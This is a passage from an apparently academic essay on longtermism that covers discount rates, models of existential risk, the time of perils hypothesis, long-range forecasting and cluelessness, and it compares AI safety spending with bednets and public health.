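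The result depends on which average we take. In 2004 the economist Christian Gollier pointed out that if we compare projects by their value at the end instead of at the beginning, the effective rate rises towards the highest possible rate. With the same two rates, a project that costs $1 today must pay back $5.30 in a century to pass Weitzman's test. To pass Gollier's, it must pay back $67, the average amount a dollar would grow to if invested at the uncertain rate. Greaves (2017), in *Discounting for Public Policy*, reports a widespread consensus that something like Weitzman's conclusion is correct, although economists still disagree about why and under exactly what conditions. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, cautions that the level and shape of a falling schedule are likely to be very sensitive to assumptions about which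 rates are possible.

Treating doubt about ethics in the same way is more controversial. Someone who thinks the correct rate of pure time preference is equally likely to be zero or 3 per cent would then average the two resulting weights, and so count a billion future deaths as at least equivalent to 500 million deaths today, however far in the future they occur. But someone certain that a high rate is correct has no reason to take this average.

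### Stern, Nordhaus and official rates

*Choosing the Future* (Millner and Heal, 2021) distinguishes two main ways to choose a discount rate, from market prices or from ethics. The dispute over Stern's review is the best-known clash between the two. Stern chose his values for δ and η mainly on ethical grounds. The American economist William Nordhaus wanted the rate to match the returns people actually get on investments, which meant higher values for both.

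In 2018 Drupp and colleagues published *Discounting Disentangled*, a survey of more than 200 experts on discounting, most of them economists. The table compares their median answers with the values Stern and Nordhaus used, and shows how much it would be worth paying now to avoid $1 million of damage in a century.

| | Pure time preference and extinction risk (δ) | η | Growth (g) | Discount rate | Worth paying now |
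|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249,000 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4,700 |
| Median expert | 0.5% | 1 | 1.6% | 2% | $138,000 |

Stern would pay about 53 times as much as Nordhaus. Only about a third of the gap between their discount rates comes from δ, the rate of pure time preference. The rest comes from economic growth and its effect on the value of money, so their dispute is a poor guide to how much later deaths should count.

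Nordhaus described η as a measure of aversion to inequality between generations, and a high value favours the present because later people will probably be richer. Stern and Chris Taylor replied that a high value would also require him to favour huge transfers from rich to poor today. If η is 3, an extra dollar does 125 times as much good for someone with a fifth of a wealthy person's resources as it does for the wealthy person. A transfer from the richer person to the poorer one would be worth making even if 99 per cent of the money were lost on the way.

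Beard and Kaczmarek think η should measure only how fast money loses its value to people as they get richer, and that a concern for equality belongs in δ. If later people will have better lives, that is a reason to give their well-being somewhat less weight. Parfit objected that some later people will be badly off, and that they should not count for less because their contemporaries are rich. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that rich people in the future can help the poor of their time more easily than we can. That is a fair answer for poverty, but after a collapse or under a permanent tyranny, there may be nobody better off who is able to help.

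More than three-quarters of the experts in the survey found a discount rate of 2 per cent acceptable. They agreed less on pure time preference. The most common answer was zero and the median was 0.5 per cent, but the mean was 1.1 per cent because some experts gave much higher figures.

In 2023 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) revised Circular A-4, its guide to judging regulations, and lowered the standard discount rate to 2 per cent, and to as little as 1.1 per cent for very distant effects. EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* quotes the later executive order in which President Trump told OMB to revoke the revision and restore the 2003 version. The rates for American regulations in 2026 are therefore 3 and 7 per cent again, although the 2003 circular lets agencies test a lower rate when a rule has important effects on later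 generations. OMB (2026) publishes separate yearly rates for non-regulatory decisions such as whether to lease or buy.

In February 2026, HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* still gave a discount rate of 3.5 per cent for short-term proposals. According to the *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review*, this consisted of 0.5 per cent for pure time preference, 2 per cent for growth, and 1 per cent for catastrophes and other large shocks. The British government has since cut the headline rate to 3 per cent, as the University of York (2026) announced. HM Treasury published its formal response to the review on 28 October, according to EconoTimes' *HM Treasury Adds Green Book Discount Rate Review Response* (2026).

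### Does discounting weaken the case for reducing existential risk?

Beard and Kaczmarek defend pure time preference but conclude that it probably does not weaken the case for reducing existential risk. They reason that because we can affect the future but not the past, people in the future can get help from us and from their own contemporaries, while people today can get help only from each other. If everyone cared equally about everybody they could affect, later people would receive more care in total.

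Beard and Kaczmarek illustrate this with a mining disaster. Two mineshafts contain trapped miners, and a tunnel between them lets rescuers pass from shaft A to shaft B but not back. Anyone can help the miners in B, but only people in A can help the miners in A. They conclude that rescuers in A should care more about the miners beside them, although every miner's life has equal value. Someone who is one of only two possible rescuers also has a stronger duty to act than someone who is one of two hundred.

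This argument fits some long-term harms much better than others. If a store of nuclear waste may leak in 500 years, twenty generations will have the chance to repair it first. If an engineered pandemic or an AI system could end humanity within decades, only people alive in those decades can prevent it. Beard and Kaczmarek's reasoning implies that our duty is strongest in such cases. They leave open what follows if we know that later people will be able to help but won't.

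They base their conclusion about existential risk on how pure time preference affects two aims. It greatly reduces the value of making a distant future slightly better, but they say it reduces the value of having a future at all by a "relatively small and unimportant" amount. They contrast this with an argument they find in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), that we should hurry to settle space because every delay wastes an enormous amount of possible well-being. But Bostrom, who did not discount at all, also put survival first. He calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Survival can therefore take priority over speed with or without pure time preference.

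The harder comparison is with helping people today, where the discount rate matters a great deal. Beard and Kaczmarek give no figure for this comparison. The table uses the restricted estimate of a hundred trillion future lives, spread evenly over a million years, and Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of what $1 billion of AI safety work achieves, with the catastrophe assumed to be imminent.

| Pure time preference | Value of all future lives, in lives today | Future lives saved per $1 billion |
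|---|---|---|
| None | 100 trillion | 1 billion |
| 0.1% a year | 100 billion | 1 million |
| 1% a year | 10 billion | 100,000 |
| 3% a year | 3.3 billion | 33,000 |
| Lloyd's floor, if set at 1/500 | At least 200 billion | At least 2 million |

The same money would also save about 83,000 people now alive, and $1 billion of bednets would save 250,000. AI safety work is therefore the better use of the money if pure time preference is below about 0.6 per cent a year. It would still be narrowly better at the median expert's rate of 0.5 per cent, but not at the mean of 1.1 per cent. At 1 per cent, the hundred trillion lives would count for little more than the number of people alive today.

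Beard and Kaczmarek's own test for what the present generation owes has a similar effect. They say we can fairly ask people today to bear a cost when the later benefits are larger than the cost would have grown to at the long-term rate of interest. At 2 per cent, a benefit 500 years away must be about 20,000 times the cost. After 2,000 years, the factor is over a hundred thousand trillion, so almost nothing that far away could pass. If they mean the test literally, most of the long future no longer counts towards the case for preventing extinction.

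Lloyd draws the opposite conclusion from a similar starting point. He compares a $3,500 donation that would save one person from malaria with a donation of the same size to reduce biological risks, which would add 500 future lives on the most favourable published estimate. If the floor for distant lives is clearly below 1/500, the donor should save the person with malaria. Lloyd finds this plausible because he thinks the duty to save one person from dying tomorrow may well be stronger than the duty to save 500 people from dying in a million years.

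That reasoning does not apply to every precaution. On the estimate for AI, safety work is still about eight times as good as bednets even if the discount levels off at 1/500. Because that work would also save 83,000 people now alive, the floor would have to be below about 1/6,000 for bednets to do better, and lower still on a larger estimate of the future. A constant yearly rate makes the far future negligible whatever its size, but a discount that levels off only divides its value by a fixed number. Lloyd and Parfit both thought that any defensible discount must level off.

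## How much does reducing risk now achieve if danger continues later?

Even if every life counts in full, with no pure time preference, the far future can count for less because humanity may escape one catastrophe and then suffer another. The survivors may never have the long line of descendants assumed in the calculations. A constant 20 per cent risk of extinction each century reduces the expected number of later lives as much as a discount rate of about 0.22 per cent a year would.

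David Thorstad uses this fact to challenge longtermism in *High risk, low reward* (2023). He accepts the total view and expected value for the sake of argument, but disputes the claim that the best ways to reduce existential risk today have astronomical value. Many people who make this claim also think the risk is very high. Ord, for example, estimates it at one in six. Thorstad argues that believing the risk is so high undermines the claim that reducing it now has astronomical value.

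### A model with constant danger

Suppose that every century of human life has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r, this century and the next with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the whole future is therefore

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If r is 20 per cent, the future is worth only four centuries. If r is 0.1 per cent, it is worth 999.

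Now suppose that a precaution cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Survival brings the value of this century, v, plus the expected value of everything afterwards, v(1 − r)/r, which together make v/r. The precaution is therefore worth

fr × v/r = fv

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on how high the risk is. If the risk is 20 per cent in every century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth adds 2 percentage points to the chance of survival, and survival is worth five centuries. At 2 per cent, the same cut adds 0.2 points, and survival is worth fifty centuries. Either way, the gain is a tenth of a century. When danger is high, a precaution prevents more of it now, but the people it saves are likely to face another catastrophe soon, and the two effects cancel out.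 Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth only v, the value of one century.

### Bigger cuts and better centuries

Halving a risk of 20 per cent may be much harder than halving a risk of 2 per cent, so it might be fairer to compare equal cuts in percentage points. On this comparison, the case for prevention looks weaker when risk is high. A one-point cut is worth 0.01v/r, which is 0.05v if it lowers the risk from 20 to 19 per cent and 0.5v if it lowers the risk from 2 to 1 per cent.

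Later centuries might also be better than this one or have more people. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by 10 per cent if every century is worth v, and if the Nth century is worth N, N² or N³ times v.

| Growth in value | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% | r = 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear (N) | 0.5v | 5v | 50v | 500v |
| Quadratic (N²) | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v | 5 million v |
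| Cubic (N³) | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v | 75 billion v |

The gain is fv/r with linear growth and fv(2 − r)/r² with quadratic growth, so in both cases the precaution is worth less when the risk is higher. With quadratic growth, someone who puts the risk at 20 per cent should value the precaution less than one ten-thousandth as much as someone who puts it at 0.2 per cent.

Cubic growth could happen if people spread through space in every direction at a steady speed, since the volume they occupied would grow with the cube of time. Thorstad doubts that they would expand so persistently, and says the expansion would have to begin soon to make much difference. If value grew by 25 per cent or more each century, the expected value of the future would be infinite even at a risk of 20 per cent a century. But Thorstad also rejects endless exponential growth, because it soon leads to absurd numbers.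 If income per person grew by 2.1 per cent a year, it would pass 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries.

An online reply, *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, argues that advanced technology might create immense well-being in a short time, so even a doomed civilization could achieve a great deal before it ended. In the model, if every later century were worth a million times as much as this one, a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk would be worth about 80,000v, even if the risk stayed at 20 per cent for ever. But the case for reducing risk now would then depend on a sudden increase in value instead of a long future. The reply accepts that this might make it more important to speed up space settlement.

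A precaution might also lower the risk in later centuries. Suppose each century has value v and carries risk r. Removing all risk for the next N centuries adds only N times v, while permanently cutting the risk in every century by a fraction f adds (v/r) × f/(1 − f). If r is 20 per cent, a permanent 10 per cent cut is worth five-ninths of v, and a permanent 90 per cent cut is worth 45v. The value grows without limit as f approaches 1, but Thorstad doubts that institutions founded today will still be protecting people in millions of years.

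### Cumulative and background risk

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) applies similar reasoning to well-known estimates. Bostrom (2013) imagined a billion people living on Earth at any one time for a billion years, which gives 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. He concluded that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives. The multiplication is correct, but the result depends on the assumption that humanity is secure for the whole billion years once it avoids this one catastrophe.

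*Cumulative risk* is the probability of at least one catastrophe over a long period. If the risk is a constant r per century, the cumulative risk over N centuries is 1 − (1 − r)^N. For humanity to have even one chance in a hundred million of lasting a billion years, r would have to be about two in a million, roughly 100,000 times lower than 20 per cent. If the risk stayed at 20 per cent, lowering this century's risk by a millionth of a percentage point would save 50 lives rather than a hundred million.

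Thorstad adds that people today have little control over cumulative risk. Each generation would have to make sacrifices mainly for the benefit of later ones, and no generation can punish its successors for being careless. If the target is an average risk of one in a million per generation, and the present generation runs a risk of one in ten, about 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk to make up for it.

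*Background risk* is the danger that a precaution leaves in place. In their estimates of the $250 billion pandemic programme's cost per year of life saved, Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that 10¹⁶ years of life are at stake and leave out every other way humanity could die out. The table compares their estimates with Thorstad's revised figures, which are based on an assumed total existential risk of 20 per cent a century.

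| Pandemics per century, by method | Original cost | Cost if pandemic risk falls in every century | Cost if it falls only in this century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 to 0.02 | $0.125 to $5 | $50 to $200 | $250 to $1,000 |
| 0.0000016 to 0.00008 | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $60,000 to $3.1 million |
| 0.00005 to 0.00014 | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 |

Bednets save a year of life for about $100, which is less than every figure in the last column. If the total risk is 1 per cent a century and the precaution works only in this century, saving a year of life still costs $13 to $50 by the method in the top row, which Greaves and MacAskill left out, but at least $1,800 by the other two methods.

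Thorstad is right that the original estimates leave out a crucial assumption. But his revised figures depend on an equally strong one, that total risk stays at 20 per cent for ever. Ord attributes most of his total to AI, and if people either solve that problem or die from it within a century, it will not keep threatening everyone a pandemic programme saves.

The third mistake Thorstad identifies concerns population. He cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which women have an average of 1.66 children and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. If so, extinction would prevent at most about three centuries' worth of lives at ten billion a century, however safe the later centuries were. He acknowledges that such long projections are uncertain, and that digital minds might multiply in ways people do not.

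### If the danger passes

Thorstad thinks the best way to defend the astronomical value of prevention is the *time of perils* hypothesis, that existential risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives this period. The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the idea. He imagined civilizations on many worlds acquiring the power to destroy themselves, and only some learning to control it in time.

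Suppose the risk is r in each of N dangerous centuries, including this one, and q in every century after that. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − q)/q

The part before the plus sign is the gain during the dangerous centuries, which is never more than fv. The part after it is the gain from the safe period. The precaution adds fr to the chance of surviving this century, humanity must then survive N − 1 more dangerous centuries, and the safe period after them is worth v(1 − q)/q.

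In this example, humanity faces a 20 per cent risk to its survival this century, and action now cuts that risk by a tenth, to 18 per cent. A later, safer period would carry a risk of 0.1 per cent a century, which makes it worth 999v, where v is the value of one century. If the danger falls to that level after this century, the gain from acting now is 0.02v + 0.02 × 999v, or about 20v. If it falls after ten centuries, the gain is only about 2.8v, because humanity has a 13 per cent chance of surviving the other nine. If the danger never falls, the gain is 0.1v. The table gives the results for other assumptions.

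| Later risk per century | After 1 century | After 2 | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

The same precaution can therefore be worth 2,000 times as much on one set of assumptions as on another, even though both put this century's risk at 20 per cent. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of this weekend with one who has the same chance on each day of this year. Both can expect long and happy lives if they survive. The first should try hard to survive the weekend, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and would do better to enjoy the time left.

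If the danger lasts only one century, doubling the risk roughly doubles the value of prevention, because the people saved go on to a safe future. If the danger lasts ten centuries, prevention is most valuable when the risk is about 10 per cent a century, and becomes less valuable as the risk rises above that.

The next table applies the model to Greaves and MacAskill's estimates of how much $1 billion would reduce each risk. It assumes ten billion lives per century and a 20 per cent risk in each dangerous century. The same money would save 250,000 lives if spent on bednets.

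| When risk falls to 0.1% a century | Asteroid survey | Health systems | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 250 lives | 90 lives | 500,000 lives |
| After ten centuries | 6,900 lives | 2,500 lives | 14 million lives |
| After one century | 50,000 lives | 18,000 lives | 100 million lives |

On the restricted estimate of a hundred trillion future lives, AI safety work did 4,000 times as much good as bednets. In this calculation, it does 400 times as much if danger falls after one century, about 55 times as much if it falls after ten, and only twice as much if it never falls. Asteroid detection and health systems do worse than bednets in every case. Thorstad's argument alone therefore does not overturn the case for AI safety work. But if danger never falls, that work loses almost all of the advantage over bednets that made the weak evidence for it seem tolerable.

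### Would space settlement or wiser institutions end the danger?

If people lived on several planets, a single catastrophe might not reach them all. Sagan thought every surviving civilization would have to settle space, and the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that humanity has no other realistic prospect of long-term survival. Thorstad agrees that settlements would protect us from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total risk from natural dangers at only about 1 in 10,000 over the next century.

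An AI system able to take control of the Earth could probably defeat a small colony on Mars, and someone who could infect every person on Earth with a hidden virus might be able to infect the colonists too. Settlements around other stars would have years of warning, but Thorstad thinks they are many millennia away. Defenders can reply that colonists on Mars would live in sealed buildings, months of travel from Earth, and would probably survive a nuclear war or an ordinary pandemic. That would be useful protection, but if most of the risk comes from AI, it would not cut the total risk from 20 to 0.1 per cent.

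Another hope is that humanity will become wise enough to handle its own power. Bostrom suggests that an optimist could expect people to become less prejudiced and more used to thinking about global risks. Ord hopes that humanity as a whole will develop virtues such as patience and unity, even if individuals do not change much. Thorstad replies that neither of them explains how greater wisdom would reduce risk so much or so quickly.

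He tests the idea on the uniting of countries under a world government. A country with 5 per cent of the world's people already has reason to care about 5 per cent of the victims. A world government would care about all of them, so safety would be at most twenty times as important to it as to that country. A united world would also have much less reason to build many of the most dangerous weapons, which states build because they fear each other. It is harder to say how long such a government would last, which matters because a few centuries of renewed rivalry could undo the gain.

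Thorstad accepts that citizens' assemblies and official representatives for future generations can help governments be more patient, but he doubts that voters would tolerate a government much more patient than they are.

### Would a richer world buy more safety?

People may demand more safety as they grow richer, even if they become no wiser. Extra consumption matters less to them, and they have better lives to lose. Some economists believe that pollution rises and then falls as countries grow richer, a pattern they call an environmental Kuznets curve. Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed in 2020 that existential risk would follow the same path. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, developed a new version of the model:

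- Technology, A, grows at a constant rate and sets the most that people can consume.
- A planner chooses what share of that maximum, x, people actually consume. They give up the rest for safety, through spending or through bans on risky products.
- The hazard rate is proportional to A^α × x^β, so new technology raises the danger and sacrifice lowers it.
- β is greater than α, so if consumption stood still and all growth went into safety, the danger would fall.

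At first the planner sacrifices no consumption for safety, and danger rises as technology advances. Later, when people are rich enough, the planner sacrifices a growing share of consumption, and danger falls. This can happen even if the planner heavily discounts the future.

Whether danger falls fast enough depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value, which η measures in the Ramsey rule. If η is greater than 1, the total risk over all time is finite, so humanity has a chance of never causing its own catastrophe. If η is 1 or less, such a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. The median expert in the 2018 survey on discounting put η at exactly 1, the highest value at which catastrophe is still certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, which they take as a central estimate from macroeconomics research.

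In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main simulation, the risk is about 0.1 per cent a year today and peaks around 2049. By their formulas, it then takes roughly twelve centuries to fall to 0.1 per cent a century. Humanity still has about a 65 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe for ever, because the risk keeps falling throughout that time. In Thorstad's model, by contrast, a risk that stays at 20 per cent a century for ten centuries leaves only an 11 per cent chance of reaching safety. A slow fall in risk can therefore leave a good chance of survival if it begins soon. The 65 per cent is not a forecast, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner set today's risk to match Stern's figure and chose the date of the peak partly to make the illustration clear.

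Thorstad criticised the 2020 version for treating consumption as the source of danger, when most people who fear extinction worry about technology. The newer model avoids this objection because technology itself raises the risk in it. He also doubts that money can always buy safety. A system for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also direct them towards it, and Ord, among others, thinks developing one would be a bad idea. If safety measures are often this dangerous, β may not be greater than α, and in that case there is no way to preserve civilization in the model.

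The most serious objection is that the model assumes a single global planner, and none exists. According to an online discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman, a co-author of *AGI and Lock-in*, complained that the 2020 version treats policy as a single decision by the whole world. A country that pays for safety bears the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit, so each country has a reason to let others pay. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise notes that a lack of coordination could prevent the risk from falling. Growing wealth may well make people want more safety, but the model does not show that governments will work together to provide it.

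Stopping growth would not guarantee safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) point out that new technology and greater wealth can reduce the danger from risky technologies that already exist. A world that stopped developing but kept its nuclear weapons would face the same risk of nuclear war every year until a war occurred.

### Could AI make the future safe?

Thorstad sets aside the argument that advanced AI could end the time of perils, explaining in a footnote that he thinks it raises too many questions for a single paper. This is a large omission, since the people who most fear AI often also expect it to transform our ability to prevent other disasters.

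Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish *state risk*, which comes from living with a technology, from *transition risk*, which comes from developing it. Nuclear arsenals create state risk for as long as they exist. Loss of control over AI may be mainly a transition risk. If people learn to build systems far more capable than themselves without losing control, they may not face the same danger in every later century. AI that works as intended might also detect new pathogens, enforce treaties on weapons and stop anyone from building dangerous AI. This protection could last if, as Finnveden and colleagues argue, AI could preserve institutions for millions of years.

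Protective AI is the most plausible way for danger to fall both quickly and very far, but there are two reasons to doubt that it would. First, a safe first system does not stop somebody else from building an unsafe one later, so the transition could happen many times. Second, an authority strong enough to block every dangerous project forever could also block every attempt to replace it, so the arrangement that reduced later risk to almost nothing could itself be a permanent tyranny.

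### Acting without knowing which model is right

Nobody knows whether risk will fall. A comment on *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an essay criticising Thorstad, objects that Thorstad takes too little account of uncertainty about which model is correct. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that risk falls from 20 to 0.1 per cent after this century and a 90 per cent chance that it stays at 20 per cent. A 10 per cent cut in this century's risk is then worth about 2.1v on average, 21 times its value if risk is certain to stay at 20 per cent. Even a 0.5 per cent chance of this fall would double that value.

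This reply supports prevention only if there is some probability that the same world is dangerous now and safe later. Suppose someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be 20 per cent in every century or 0.1 per cent in every century. A 10 per cent cut in this century's risk is worth 0.1v in both cases, so its average value is also 0.1v. It would be a mistake to combine the high risk from one possibility with the long future from the other.

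A sceptic can reply that this path is oddly convenient, since risk must rise sharply, fall almost to nothing and stay there. But a permanent risk of 20 per cent a century would also break with the past, and if people survived many more centuries, the risk would probably have fallen. It seems unreasonable to be 99.5 per cent sure that it will never fall. Gains worth thousands of centuries, however, require the risk to fall very low. If there is a 10 per cent chance of safety after this century, the later risk in that case would have to be about two in a million per century for a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk to be worth 1,000v.

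## Can effects on the far future be foreseen, and should very small probabilities decide?

Events other than a second catastrophe could also cancel the gain from preventing extinction. Tarsney points out that if humanity died out, another intelligent species might evolve on Earth or arrive from elsewhere. From then on there would be a civilization whether or not anyone had prevented the extinction. He uses a model to work out how rare such events must be for money spent on the far future to do more good than money spent on public health.

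### How quickly does our influence fade?

Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. At about $3,000 a life, public health programmes would save about 333 people and give each of them 30 more years, or 10,000 healthy years in total. The alternative is to reduce existential risk, and he counts only the benefits that come more than 1,000 years from now. Their expected value is

p × ∫ V(t) e^(−rt) dt

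- p is the increase in the probability that civilization will still exist in 1,000 years.
- V(t) is the value, in each year t after that, of having a civilization instead of none.
- r is the yearly rate of events that cancel the difference, and e^(−rt) is the probability that none has happened by year t.

The integral adds up the results for all later years. If r is 1 in 10,000, the precaution has a 37 per cent chance of still making a difference after 10,000 years, but a 0.005 per cent chance after 100,000.

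Tarsney chose most of his values to be unfavorable to longtermism. For p, he supposes that if everyone worked only on survival for a thousand years, humanity's chance of lasting that long would rise by one percentage point. A million dollars pays for 20,000 hours of work, about two trillionths of the total, so p is 1 in 50 trillion. For V, he assumes that people on Earth will keep living six billion healthy years of life each year. In one version of the model, people never leave the Solar System. In the other, they start to settle other stars 1,000 years from now, spread in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light, and average 300 million people per star. Ten thousand years after setting out, they would have reached about 92,000 stars, with a combined population 4,600 times Earth's.

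The table shows the good the precaution does as a multiple of the good the same money would do in public health. The precaution is the better use of the money wherever the figure is above 1.

| Yearly rate of cancelling events | If people settle other stars | If people stay on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
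| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 1 million | 47 million | 0.01 |
| 1 in 100 million | 450 billion | 1.2 |

If people settle other stars, the precaution is the better choice as long as cancelling events happen less than about once in 7,400 years. Making these events ten times rarer can make the precaution 10,000 times more valuable, because its value grows with the cube of time and lasts ten times as long. If people stay on Earth, the precaution is better only if such events happen less than about once in 80 million years. Tarsney considers this extremely demanding, since the chance that another intelligent species evolves on Earth could exceed that rate by itself. A risk of 20 per cent a century, or about 1 in 450 a year, is far above both limits.

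The result for Earth depends heavily on p. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI safety implies that $1 million lowers the risk of catastrophe this century by 1 in 100 million, which is 500,000 times Tarsney's figure. If p were that high, the precaution would win without any space settlement whenever r was below 0.6 per cent a year. Other disasters over the next thousand years would remove some of the gain, so p would be somewhat lower. Someone who accepts Tarsney's value of p therefore needs to assume that people will settle the stars, but someone who thinks money can do a fair amount about AI risk doesn't.

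Nobody knows which version of the model is right. Tarsney suggests assigning a probability of at least one in a thousand to space settlement and, if that happens, at least one in a thousand to cancelling events occurring no more than once in a million years. With those probabilities, the precaution does about 47 times as much expected good as public health. But nearly all of this value comes from a future with a one in a million chance of happening, and even in that future the money has a 1 in 50 trillion chance of changing the outcome, which makes the combined probability 2 in 10²⁰.

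The figure rises further if we add tiny chances of very fast space travel and of stars surrounded by computers that run vast numbers of happy minds. The precaution then does over 100 billion times as much good as public health. An anonymous reviewer told Tarsney that the probability of such assumptions might be as low as 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which would make their effect on the result negligible. Tarsney thinks this estimate is overconfident but admits that his own minimum probabilities are partly subjective.

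Tarsney measures how much a decision depends on such long shots by asking how many of the best and worst possibilities we could ignore before the ranking changed. With his pessimistic figures, ignoring those with a probability of 1 in 10¹⁸ might be enough to make public health the better choice. If $1 million lowered the risk by 1 in 10 million, and the favourable assumptions about the future were each more likely than not, we might have to ignore possibilities as likely as 1 in 100 million to get the same result.

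The model also assumes that a civilization stays good for as long as it exists. If civilizations drift between good and terrible conditions, ensuring that a civilization exists might have an expected value close to zero. Tarsney replies that the good and the bad would then have to balance almost exactly, which would be a strange coincidence. That is a fair reply, but the bad could still outweigh the good.

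### How accurate are long-range forecasts?

Tarsney thinks our main problem is ignorance, not lack of power. He imagines a person with ordinary abilities who knows the exact probability of every result of every possible act. This person could write a book of instructions for the world's most important people, with enough new theorems and correct predictions to convince them to follow it.

Real forecasters do much worse. The psychologist Philip Tetlock reported that the accuracy of experts' political and economic predictions fell towards chance about five years ahead. In 2015 he and Dan Gardner wrote that nobody can predict such matters ten years ahead, apart from the obvious and a few lucky hits. Tarsney suspects that this is too pessimistic, because the experts in Tetlock's data still did significantly better than chance. Technology may be even harder to predict. In 2013 Fye and colleagues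 found statistical evidence that long-term technology forecasts have "a worse success rate than a random guess".

In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser reviewed research on forecasts of ten years or more and found that it supports few firm conclusions, even about forecasts of that length. Many of the forecasts were vague, gave no probabilities, or were hard to rate for difficulty. A forecaster can score well by predicting easy things, so a success rate is hard to interpret without a measure of difficulty. Tarsney knows of no set of forecasts that could be used to measure accuracy more than a century ahead. He allows that the founders of family fortunes may have foreseen some effects on their distant heirs. Benjamin Franklin made two gifts that grew for two centuries, as he intended.

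In some complex systems, such as the weather, tiny initial differences grow into very large ones. If societies behave the same way, better data will extend our forecasts only a little.

This evidence counts against some long-term plans more than others. Shaping the political institutions of the year 3000 requires predicting how people will respond over many generations. Preventing extinction doesn't require predicting what later people will do, because extinction is hard to reverse. It does require predicting whether a given precaution will lower the risk over the next few decades, and forecasters have a poor record over that period too. The risk from buried nuclear waste is easier to forecast in one respect, because its radioactivity is predictable, but nobody can say who will be living near it.

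### When we cannot tell whether an act helps

Even a good forecaster might not know whether an act will do more good than harm in the long run. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves gives the example of helping an old woman across the road. The delay affects when other people get home, and so which children some of them conceive. Those children and their descendants will do far more good and harm than the help itself did.

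We cannot assume that these effects will roughly cancel out. If someone takes 10,000 steps, each equally likely to be forwards or backwards, they will end up an average of about 80 steps from the start, and that average grows with the number of steps. Helping the woman therefore has about a 50 per cent chance of making history worse.

Greaves calls this *simple cluelessness* and argues that it is harmless. For every story in which helping the woman leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. The unforeseeable effects therefore cancel out in the expected value, though not in the actual outcome, so the choice depends on the foreseeable benefit.

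This argument relies on a *principle of indifference*, by which we should give two possibilities equal probability if our evidence favours neither. The principle gives contradictory results if applied carelessly. If we know nothing about a book's colour, the probability that it is red seems to be one half if we divide the possibilities into red and not red, but one tenth if we divide them into ten colours. Greaves accepts that the principle needs limits that nobody has yet worked out, but points out that medical researchers rely on something like it when they interpret trials.

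*Complex cluelessness* arises when we have specific reasons to expect good long-term effects, different reasons to expect bad ones, and no clear way to weigh them. Suppose an AI company discovers a training method that makes its systems follow instructions more reliably. The method prevents accidents, but it also makes the systems easier to sell, so investment rises, competitors speed up, and researchers have less time to solve harder safety problems. The good and bad effects come about in different ways, so we have no reason to assume that they cancel out. If the method lowers the risk of extinction by 2 percentage points and the lost time raises it by 1 to 4 points, then with a hundred trillion lives at stake, the expected effect is anywhere from a trillion lives saved to two trillion lost.

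Greaves suggests that a reasonable person in this position may have a whole range of probabilities instead of a single one. In the example, some of those probabilities favour publishing the method and others favour keeping it secret. She compares three rules for making such choices:

- An act is permissible unless some alternative is better on every probability in the range. The company may then do either.
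- An act is permissible only if no alternative is better on any of them. The company may then do neither.
- If the probabilities disagree, there is no definite answer about whether an act is permissible.

Greaves finds the last rule the most promising because it best explains why such decisions feel uncomfortable. Under the first rule, choosing would be like picking between two equally good options, which doesn't trouble most people. But she allows that the sceptics may be right, and that we should settle on our best estimate and act on it. She also notes that choosing a career or deciding whether to go to war has the same structure, and that most people learn to make such choices without being sure. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a short reply to her paper, argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

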